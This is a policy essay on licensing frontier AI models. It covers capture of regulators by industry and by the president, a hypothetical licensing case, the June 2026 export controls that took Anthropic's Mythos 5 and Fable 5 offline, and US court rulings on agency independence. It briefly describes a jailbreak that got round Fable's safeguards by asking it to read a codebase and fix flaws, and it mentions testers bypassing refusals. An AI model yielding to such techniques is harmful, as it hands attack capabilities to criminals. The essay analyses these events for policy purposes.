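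Officials also have to find out what companies are doing. They could ask for information, require regular reports, send in auditors and protect whistleblowers. Foreign spies would want the information collected, so the white paper recommends collecting only what is clearly necessary and letting few people read it.

Companies might at first certify their own compliance, but Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. They proposed a supervisory authority that could demand documents, inspect premises, and publicly name and fine companies that broke the rules. In an extreme case, it could shut a company out of the market. Their example of such a case was a developer that kept releasing models useful to cybercriminals, ignored the regulator's explicit instructions, and so contributed to billions of dollars of damage.

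A licence requires a company to show that it meets the standards in advance, whereas a fine comes after the damage. The simpler version is a licence for deployment, like the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. The company would keep the licence as long as it met the standards. Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence for development might also be necessary. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use new models internally and give testers access well before launch. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that its security was adequate and assess the risks before it started training.

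The law sometimes requires permission to develop something, though less often than it requires permission to sell it. American rules require a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass a security check and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the company, but they did not pursue the difference. It matters a good deal if the government is unreliable, because an official who can withdraw a company's general licence threatens everything it sells, rather than the one product at risk when an official can withhold a licence for a single model.

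They also proposed that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model makes the risk significantly higher than it would be without the model. If anyone can already find out how to make a certain weapon, a model that explains how adds little risk. Three years later, the American government and Anthropic disagreed about almost exactly this point.

### Expertise, capture and the choice of agency

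The white paper has a short section on what should be in place before a government gets strong enforcement powers. Anderljung and colleagues worried that rushed rules would be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, or would burden research that makes models safer. They also worried that a regulator without enough experts could be captured by industry and would enforce little.

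A footnote lists possible remedies, all of them standard protections against industry capture. Many different interest groups could help write the rules, and the regulator could rely on independent experts and reassess its regulations regularly. Former officials might have to wait before taking jobs with companies they had supervised, and staff could rotate between posts. Most of these measures would probably help, though rotation may be difficult because few governments employ even a dozen people who understand the models. None of the measures would do much to stop a president from putting pressure on the head of the agency.

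Anderljung and colleagues did see the danger of executive capture. In their closing list of uncertainties, they wrote that narrow political interests, or corrupt or authoritarian regimes, might abuse the power to restrict frontier models. They asked where this authority should sit, what checks it would need, and how little power would be enough. They declined to say which agency should hold it, though they called the question very important. Leaving these questions open is reasonable in a preliminary paper, but the answers determine whether the scheme is safe to build.

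At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman called for an agency to license work above a certain scale of capabilities. He also asked for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. The hearing showed how hard it might be to staff such an agency. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run it, Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations. Senator Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

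Altman's offer was probably just polite, and the people he recommended might have been excellent. But a senator looking for someone who could run a licensing office has few people to ask outside the companies that would need its licences.

### The case that licensing cannot work

In June 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the more basic objection that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. (The CSET study is by a different Narayanan.) The knowledge needed to build large models had already spread widely and training was getting cheaper, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous models out of circulation would have to control more and more developers.

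Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that licensing could make things worse. Licences favour companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so fewer companies would supply the models that everyone else builds on. A flaw in one of those models would then be a flaw in thousands of products. They preferred to strengthen what attackers target, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before criminals use them.

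The white paper contains some evidence for their view. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week people had posted it on several websites. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Google's DeepMind seems to have had a better model seven months later. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Bengio and colleagues estimated, a developer can match a given model five years later with about 1% of the original compute.

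This is a strong argument against expecting a licence to keep a capability rare for ever, but a weaker one against using licences to delay its spread. If a new model can break into hospital computers, it helps to have eighteen months before every criminal has something similar, provided that hospitals use that time to repair their systems. Anderljung and colleagues largely accepted the factual premise too. They wrote that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments should probably put more effort into regulating use and protecting against harm.

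Narayanan and Kapoor's point about concentration is more serious under a bad government. A president who wants favours from the AI industry will get them much more easily from three licensed companies than from three hundred unlicensed ones.

### One application under five governments

Much depends on who runs the licensing office. Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release a model trained with 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little above a legal threshold of 10²⁶. The model is extremely good at finding flaws in software. Larkfield has trained it to refuse requests that look like attacks, but outside testers tried forty ways of getting round the refusals and three worked. The office has 60 working days to decide, and by law must approve the model if its safeguards keep the added danger low.

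A competent, independent office first repeats the three successful attacks. Two reveal only flaws that models already on sale can find. The third produces working break-in code that no other existing model can write. The office licenses the model for use by 200 vetted organisations that defend computer networks, publishes its reasons without the dangerous details, and tells Larkfield which result would earn a full licence. Larkfield repairs the safeguard in seven weeks. It complains about the lost revenue, and its rivals complain that the office was too lenient, but all of them can read the reasons for the decision.

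Now suppose the same honest office has four examiners and three applications due at once. The examiners can spend 80 working days on each application, but a proper check takes 300. They read Larkfield's own summary and repeat none of the attacks. If the office has made no decision by day 60, the outcome depends on a clause that hardly anyone debated when the law passed. The public gets the break-in code if the clause treats a missed deadline as approval. If it treats one as refusal, every new frontier model in the country waits, and the companies with the best lobbyists ask for exemptions.

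An office captured by industry can be too lenient with the largest developers and too strict with start-ups. The official test came from a committee whose technical members all worked for the largest developers. If Larkfield is one of those developers, the test closely resembles what its engineers already do and omits the dangerous attack, so the office approves the model on day 20. If Larkfield is a start-up, it must spend $15 million on tests designed for a company fifty times its size.

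The examiners may do excellent work even if the president directs the office. They repeat the attacks, find the real danger and recommend the limited licence. But Larkfield's chief executive has recently refused a government contract, and after a call from the White House the head of the office puts the application "under further review", with no date and no reasons. A company friendlier to the president gets a full licence although its model failed against seven of the forty attacks. Larkfield signs the contract, and its licence arrives three days later. The examiners' skill has helped the president, because they found a genuine defect that he can cite. He may not need to do this again, because other companies will know what happened to Larkfield.

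The erratic government grants the limited licence in March. In May a new minister, worried about foreign competition, abolishes licences, and Larkfield releases the model to everyone with the fault unrepaired. In August criminals use another company's model to close a port, and the government suspends all frontier models. In October it restores those that pass a new test, which has little in common with the one Larkfield prepared for in the spring. Someone could defend each of these decisions. But given how often the rules change, it is sensible for Larkfield to release whatever it has while release is legal, and to spend little on safeguards until it knows which test will apply.

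More money for examiners would solve the problem of the understaffed office and none of the others.

### How Anthropic's models went offline

Congress never passed a licensing law of this kind. The closest test came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to control two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding unknown software flaws and turning them into attacks, and Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. Fable 5, released on 9 June, was a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected.

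Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The administration acted against only one company, although *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

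Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details.

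At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

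Lutnick seems to have intended the letter to take the models offline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called him that evening after realising that this would effectively be the result, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal. A US official later told Axios that Lutnick had acted at President Trump's direction. If the account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) is right, the rule about foreigners was a legal means of withdrawing the models from Americans as well.

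Anderljung and colleagues had recommended that developers keep the ability to withdraw a released model quickly, and Anthropic withdrew one in under five hours. The technical part of the design worked very well, and the difficulties were in how the government decided to use it.

### What evidence the government had

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and saw a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. The company argued that if regulators applied this standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model.

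Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that network defenders would normally ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

The administration maintained that the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous capabilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. A US official said the government had run its own tests. Another official told Axios that competing models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the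 level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for treating the problem as isolated, and thought a quick fix or pause would have prevented the controls.

Under the white paper's rule, Anthropic has the better case about the demonstration itself, because this use of the jailbreak adds hardly any risk if other models find the same flaws. But finding a few small flaws doesn't show what the technique could do on a more capable model, and a cautious regulator could reasonably want to know. The government's own tests might answer that question, but officials published neither the results nor the letter, so outsiders can't check whether they had good grounds or only a pretext.

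The jailbreak was also not the only reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, which the press identified as SK Telecom. SK denied any basis for linking it to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

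This makes the decision look less impulsive and gives the administration a more respectable reason to use export law in particular. It doesn't explain why Anthropic should have had to guess what the concern was.

Anthropic had also clashed with the administration before. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, had accused Anthropic of frightening people to capture its regulators.

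No public evidence shows that the June controls were revenge for any of this. But an official with a good security reason needs to be able to show it, especially when his colleagues dislike the company involved.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the NSA and CAISI, the federal testing body, rejected the first repairs as inadequate. Agency heads approved later versions one at a time. By then the dispute had become fairly technical, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

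On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access, as did about 100 selected users, including large American companies and government agencies. As Reddie (2026) observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the letter did little to settle whether export controls were a suitable tool at all for models that stay on American servers and are only accessed from abroad.

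Fable remained blocked for four more days, although it was the version with the stronger safeguards. The delay makes some sense, because anyone could use Fable, whereas the government knew who would be using Mythos. A competent licensing office might have done the same, as the one in the Larkfield example did.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. So the intervention did improve safety, though perhaps only slightly if the jailbreak was as minor as the company claimed.

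The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by a large law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or used a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such use under export control law. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, and the controls ended while the case was pending.

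### The licence that Trump had ruled out

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on the same subject. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called it a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft a few hours before the signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary system. Agencies were to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the NSA would then decide, after consulting others, which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers who took part could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

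Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. On 12 June the administration required one, with Lutnick acting under export law. Lawyers can reconcile the two, because section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority other laws give them. Still, a company that had read the order as a promise not to require licences would have been badly mistaken.

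The order also lacks most of what the white paper proposed to accompany a licence. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that academics and consumer representatives help write the standards, but the order's standard is secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public test of cyberattack skills would help attackers. But the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. These partners get early use of the best defensive tool available, so being chosen is worth a lot of money.

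*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes separating these roles. Federally funded research centres would check the tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for partners. Because the centres take no money from AI companies, this would help against industry capture. But they depend on Defense Department contracts, so they are a poor protection against the president. The published criteria are the more useful half of the proposal, because a rejected company could cite them.

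The agencies had until 1 August to complete the tests and the voluntary framework. CBS News reported in September that the government had still not published the testing framework. Lack of capacity may be part of the reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which resources would fund the technical work.

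Meanwhile the informal system spread to OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards a repeatable process. A week later, according to Axios, wider release was still on hold and OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government. The government had issued no public order against the company. An official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the dispute called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

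### Two readings of June

On one reading, these events show how an administration like this one uses the power to permit AI models. The president directed the decision against a company that his officials disliked. They gave it 90 minutes and few reasons, and made the legal argument fit the result they wanted. OpenAI then accepted restrictions without a formal order, as other companies did after watching Larkfield. The policy was also erratic. Within forty days Trump rejected one order and signed another that disclaimed licensing, and his commerce secretary then imposed a licence, relaxed it and removed it. Supporters of licensing have to explain why a statute would have made these people behave differently.

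The other reading is that officials had what looked like a serious warning but no licensing statute to deal with it, so they used the nearest law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) argues that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private orders to single companies. Anthropic similarly wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

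The second reading has much to support it. It explains why the order concerned foreigners when the worry was about hackers of any nationality, and why all users lost a model that officials might otherwise have restricted to vetted users. It also explains the timing, since a licensing office would have had to decide about Fable before 9 June. Instead, the government could hear about the release, say nothing and change its mind on the fourth day.

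But the missing statute is only part of the explanation. Lutnick chose to withhold his reasons from the company and to ignore other models that, according to outside experts, had the same weakness, though export law required neither. The same officials could make similar choices about a licence even under a statute. The president-directed office in the Larkfield example had a statute, a deadline and good examiners.

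The facts are also milder than the worst version of the first reading. Specialists tested the repairs, the controls ended after eighteen days, and there is no public sign that Anthropic had to give up its position on weapons or surveillance to get its models back. On the invented scale used earlier, where a captured licensing authority scored −6, June 2026 might be a −1 or −2 for those directly affected. The longer-term harm could be greater. Anthropic had told the government about Fable in advance and Amazon had reported a flaw, and the resulting shutdown cost both companies money, so the next company to find a flaw may tell fewer people.

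A good statute would probably have improved matters in June by requiring written reasons, equal treatment of similar models and a quick appeal. But export law would have remained in force, so an administration that disliked the new procedure could still have sent the same letter. To bind such a government, a licensing law would have to bar officials from using other powers to get round it. Even then, a company would need a court willing to act within days, because a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in the months a lawsuit usually takes.

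## Regulators independent of industry and of the president

Many people who supported AI licensing in 2023 hoped to keep politics out of it by creating an expert agency outside the ordinary government departments. Its leaders would not take orders from the president, and its staff would not be hoping for jobs at the companies they inspected.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made the best-known proposal of this kind on 8 September 2023. They led the subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year.

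The outline published by Senator Blumenthal's office proposes an "independent oversight body" to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before release, manage risks and data properly, and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and serious failures. State attorneys general might share enforcement, and people harmed by an AI system could sue the company.

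Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to guard against industry capture, partly by limiting movement between the regulator and the companies. They called the body "independent" but proposed nothing else to protect it from a president. Their outline doesn't specify who would run it, how long they would serve, who could dismiss them or how it would be funded.

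Large AI companies disagreed about creating an independent agency. Altman supported one, but *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* (Kang, 2023) reported that IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office. This disagreement is evidence against seeing the proposal simply as an industry plan.

In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would put a programme for testing advanced AI in the Department of Energy, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

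### The agencies offered as models

Supporters of a new agency usually pointed to existing ones. At the May 2023 hearing, Gary Marcus asked for a safety review before release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Each agency requires a company to convince government specialists that a product is safe before using or selling it. These agencies are good evidence that technical licensing can work for decades.

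The NRC, FDA and FAA are less helpful as models of independence, because only the NRC had legal protection from the president. The five commissioners who run it serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and its commissioner has no fixed term. The FAA's administrator has a five-year term but no protection from dismissal. For their independence, both agencies relied on custom, professional staff and the political risk of overruling a doctor or an engineer about safety.

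### How insulation works

Staggered terms delay a president's control of a commission. If five commissioners serve five-year terms and one seat opens each year, a new president needs about three years to appoint a majority. With seven-year terms, it takes just over four. A limit on seats per party means some commissioners will still come from outside the president's party.

The arrangement fails if the president can end a commissioner's term at will, so it depends on a rule that commissioners can be removed only for cause. If a commissioner refuses a licence to the president's friend, the president can then remove her only by alleging misconduct and, if she sues, defending the allegation in court.

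Control over an agency's funding is another way to put pressure on it. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, though Congress must still approve the spending. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, pays its costs out of its own income and needs no annual vote. But fees can weaken an agency's independence from industry. The FDA renegotiates its fees with drug companies every five years, which gives them a regular chance to ask for faster reviews.

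American agencies must also give reasons for their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can overturn an arbitrary decision, and judges consider the reasons the agency gave at the time rather than ones its lawyers think of later. This review sometimes exposes political interference. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the commerce secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason he gave was evidently not the real one. But the ruling came fifteen months after he announced the question, and a similar delay would be too long for most frontier models.

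### Industry capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of industry capture, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and get governments to run it mainly for their benefit. Governments can give companies subsidies and protection from competitors. A few large companies gain a lot from such protection and can afford to lobby for it, while each customer loses too little to object. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not admitted a single new major carrier since 1938.

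The theory fits frontier AI fairly well, because a few large developers would benefit if licences kept start-ups out. But it is too easy to apply, since companies sometimes support a rule because it is good, and a regulator who agrees with them may simply find their argument convincing.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture must explain what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss distinguished weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation.

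Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals, so Stigler's barriers to competitors were only part of the concern. These are informed opinions about how influence works, but they don't establish that it changed any particular law.

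OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act is stronger evidence. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials the previous year that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. The text that the European Parliament then approved did not treat them as high-risk in themselves, an outcome OpenAI clearly intended and worked for. It is harder to know whether OpenAI caused that outcome, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. People also still disagree about whether it harmed the public.

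A respected agency can also get too close to the industry it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019.

### Executive capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would miss much of the danger from a president. In the Larkfield example, no company intended or lobbied for the White House's delay, so it isn't capture in their sense.

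The white paper's remedies for industry capture don't do much to protect regulators from presidential pressure. A two-year ban on working for AI companies may even make an official a little more dependent on the president, because her next job will probably have to be in government. The main protection against this pressure was that officials could be removed only for cause, and most American regulators lost that protection in 2026.

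### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law gave them the same protection from dismissal as the NRC's commissioners. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow the 1935 precedent.

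On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials who use part of it act as his assistants, so he must be able to dismiss them at will. The 1935 justices had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which is executive work. An AI licensing authority would almost certainly do some of the same work.

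Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. She explained that other protections would weaken along with this one. A president can get around a limit on how many members come from one party by dismissing everyone from the other, and a long term gives little protection if he can end it at any time. By then the FTC had only two commissioners.

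The ruling may also weaken civil service protections. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was exceptionally broad, and she thought it notable that the majority made no exception for those protections. The justices did not decide whether the ruling affects them. The question matters for AI because the examiners who test a model's safeguards would be civil servants.

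The ruling is also likely to make policy less stable. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's note, predicts that policy may swing more between administrations because each president can now replace an agency's leaders at once. The ruling makes it easier for a government to be erratic, even if no president uses an agency for private ends.

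A careful lawyer could have seen the danger in September 2023. In 2020, the Court had struck down the same protection for an agency with a single head and written that part of the 1935 reasoning had "not withstood the test of time". In April 2023, Trump had promised to take control of independent regulators. Blumenthal and Hawley could still reasonably propose an independent body, because the protection for commissions remained good law, but they had good reason to plan for the body losing its independence.

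### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the justices voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. He had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. The majority held that "cause" must imply unfitness for the job, and that Cook was entitled to at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

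They also held that the protection itself was constitutional, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Roberts argued from history that the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the first two national banks, which Congress deliberately kept outside the president's control. But the majority did not fully define "cause", so Trump could try again, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*.

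An AI regulator can't easily use this exception, because it depends on a tradition of independent monetary policy going back to the founders, and AI regulation has no such tradition. The reasoning behind the exception does apply quite well to AI. Roberts wrote that even a suspicion of political manipulation could do great harm, and the same is true of safety approvals. Congress could try having the Federal Reserve license AI, though that would be strange. Sotomayor asked what would happen if Congress gave the central bank functions beyond its historical ones, and the majority did not answer.

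### The case for presidential control

The democratic argument for the ruling is serious. A decision about a frontier model could affect millions of people. Voters can't remove five unelected commissioners who decide badly, but they know whom to blame if the president is responsible. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complains that FTC commissioners could set policy, bring cases and judge them "with no meaningful check on their power".

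Roberts added that agencies outside the president's control don't escape politics and often come to depend more on Congress. The history of the 1935 case gives him some support. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the case, seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty, and perhaps through his close connections with timber interests that an FTC investigation had hurt. So the first commissioner to benefit from the protection looks rather like an example of industry capture. A president who can't dismiss such a commissioner can't free the agency from the industry's influence.

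The argument from accountability is a good reply to anyone who thinks independence is always an improvement, but it works only if voters find out what the president did. If he calls the head of the agency and the agency puts Larkfield's application "under further review", voters see only a delay. Even if the call becomes public, voters choose a president for many reasons besides AI, and they can't vote him out in his last term.

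Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about its consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps assuming that presidents would not control them. He wrote that a company might survive one hostile agency but perhaps not several acting together. One of his examples of how agencies use their powers was the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. In 2025 its chairman suggested that the agency might take action if broadcasters did nothing about a comedian's remarks.

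### What happened to the model agencies

The NRC's independence had already suffered a year before the ruling. On 13 June 2025 a White House official dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in a brief email. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the email gave no reason, and that a White House spokeswoman said organisations do better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025) notes that Hanson's term ran until 2029. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that no president had fired a commissioner since the agency began in 1975.

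Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order to reform the NRC, which he blamed for failing to approve reactors. The complaint has some merit, because the United States had built very few reactors for decades and a regulator can harm the public by being too slow. *White House fires NRC commissioner* (Behr, 2025) described speculation that the White House wanted a much stronger role in regulating the safety of new reactors, which Trump considered essential for powering AI.

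Safety campaigners objected to the dismissal, and so did the American Nuclear Society (2025), which wants more reactors. The society warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay the expansion of nuclear power. The dismissal gave the other commissioners a reason to be careful. One of them, Bradley Crowell, told a Senate committee that September that the administration could fire him on any given day. A single dismissal does not show that the NRC's safety decisions got worse.

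The other two agencies came under pressure without a court ruling. Michael Whitaker, the FAA's administrator, left on the day Trump took office in January 2025, about fifteen months into his five-year term. Elon Musk, then one of Trump's closest advisers, had called for Whitaker's resignation after the FAA proposed fining Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, about $633,000. Whitaker did not publicly give that as his reason for leaving, but the next administrator will probably keep it in mind when deciding whether to penalize another well-connected company.

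In March 2025 the health department announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA. Peter Marks, who led vaccine regulation, resigned under pressure the same week, writing that the health secretary wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". Later that year the agency began offering much faster reviews for drugs that served national priorities, and some of these reviews went to companies that had agreed with Trump to cut prices. This may be a good bargain for patients, but it also makes the speed of a safety review part of a company's deal with the president.

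### What an American statute can still contain

Congress can still write a fairly detailed AI licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is the source for much of what the law could include. Most of the framework's other features raise no new constitutional problem.

| Feature | Available for a licensing agency? | Use against a president who interferes |
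|---|---|---|
| Removal of its leaders only for cause | Very probably not | None |
| Fixed terms and party limits | Yes, but he can dismiss members early | Little |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | Little |
| Fees from developers | Yes | Some protection from budget cuts, none from orders |
| Senate confirmation | Yes | Some, when he appoints someone |
| Published criteria and written reasons | Yes | Makes favours easier to see |
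| Court review | Yes | Can cancel an arbitrary decision, though slowly |
| Quorum and supermajority rules | Yes | Can block decisions, including good ones |
| State enforcement and private lawsuits | Yes | Strong, because he doesn't control them |

The supermajority rule makes it harder for a president to push a decision through the commission, but easier for him to stop it from acting. Suppose a commission has five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needs four votes to act. If the president wants a licence for a friend, he needs at least one vote from the other party. But if he wants no regulation at all, he can dismiss two commissioners, and the remaining three can't act. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

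State enforcement and private lawsuits were a minor part of the framework, but they are now its most independent part. They mostly apply after someone has been hurt, so they can't replace a decision about whether to release a dangerous model.

Congress might also be able to protect an agency that only collects information. In *Slaughter*, Roberts repeated an older distinction between suing people, which is executive work, and investigating to help Congress, which may not be. An office that measured AI and reported to Congress, much as Whittlestone and Clark wanted, might therefore have a head protected from at-will removal, although the justices did not settle the point. But such an office could not grant licences or fine anyone. Congress can thus give the most independence to the regulators with the least power, which is roughly the opposite of what the 2023 designs needed.

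Strong powers are also hard to take back. Congress can grant them by a simple majority, but as Gorsuch pointed out, it may need two-thirds of both houses to take them back if the president vetoes the change. A licensing law could avoid this by expiring after four years unless Congress renewed it. That would limit misuse but make the scheme more likely to lapse.

### Europe and Britain

EU law can protect a regulator from its own national government. It requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken the law by ending its supervisor's six-year term early. By then the supervisor had been out of his job for more than two years. The protection is weaker for frontier AI. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. National governments may not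 give commissioners instructions, but the office has no similar protection from the Commission, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States.

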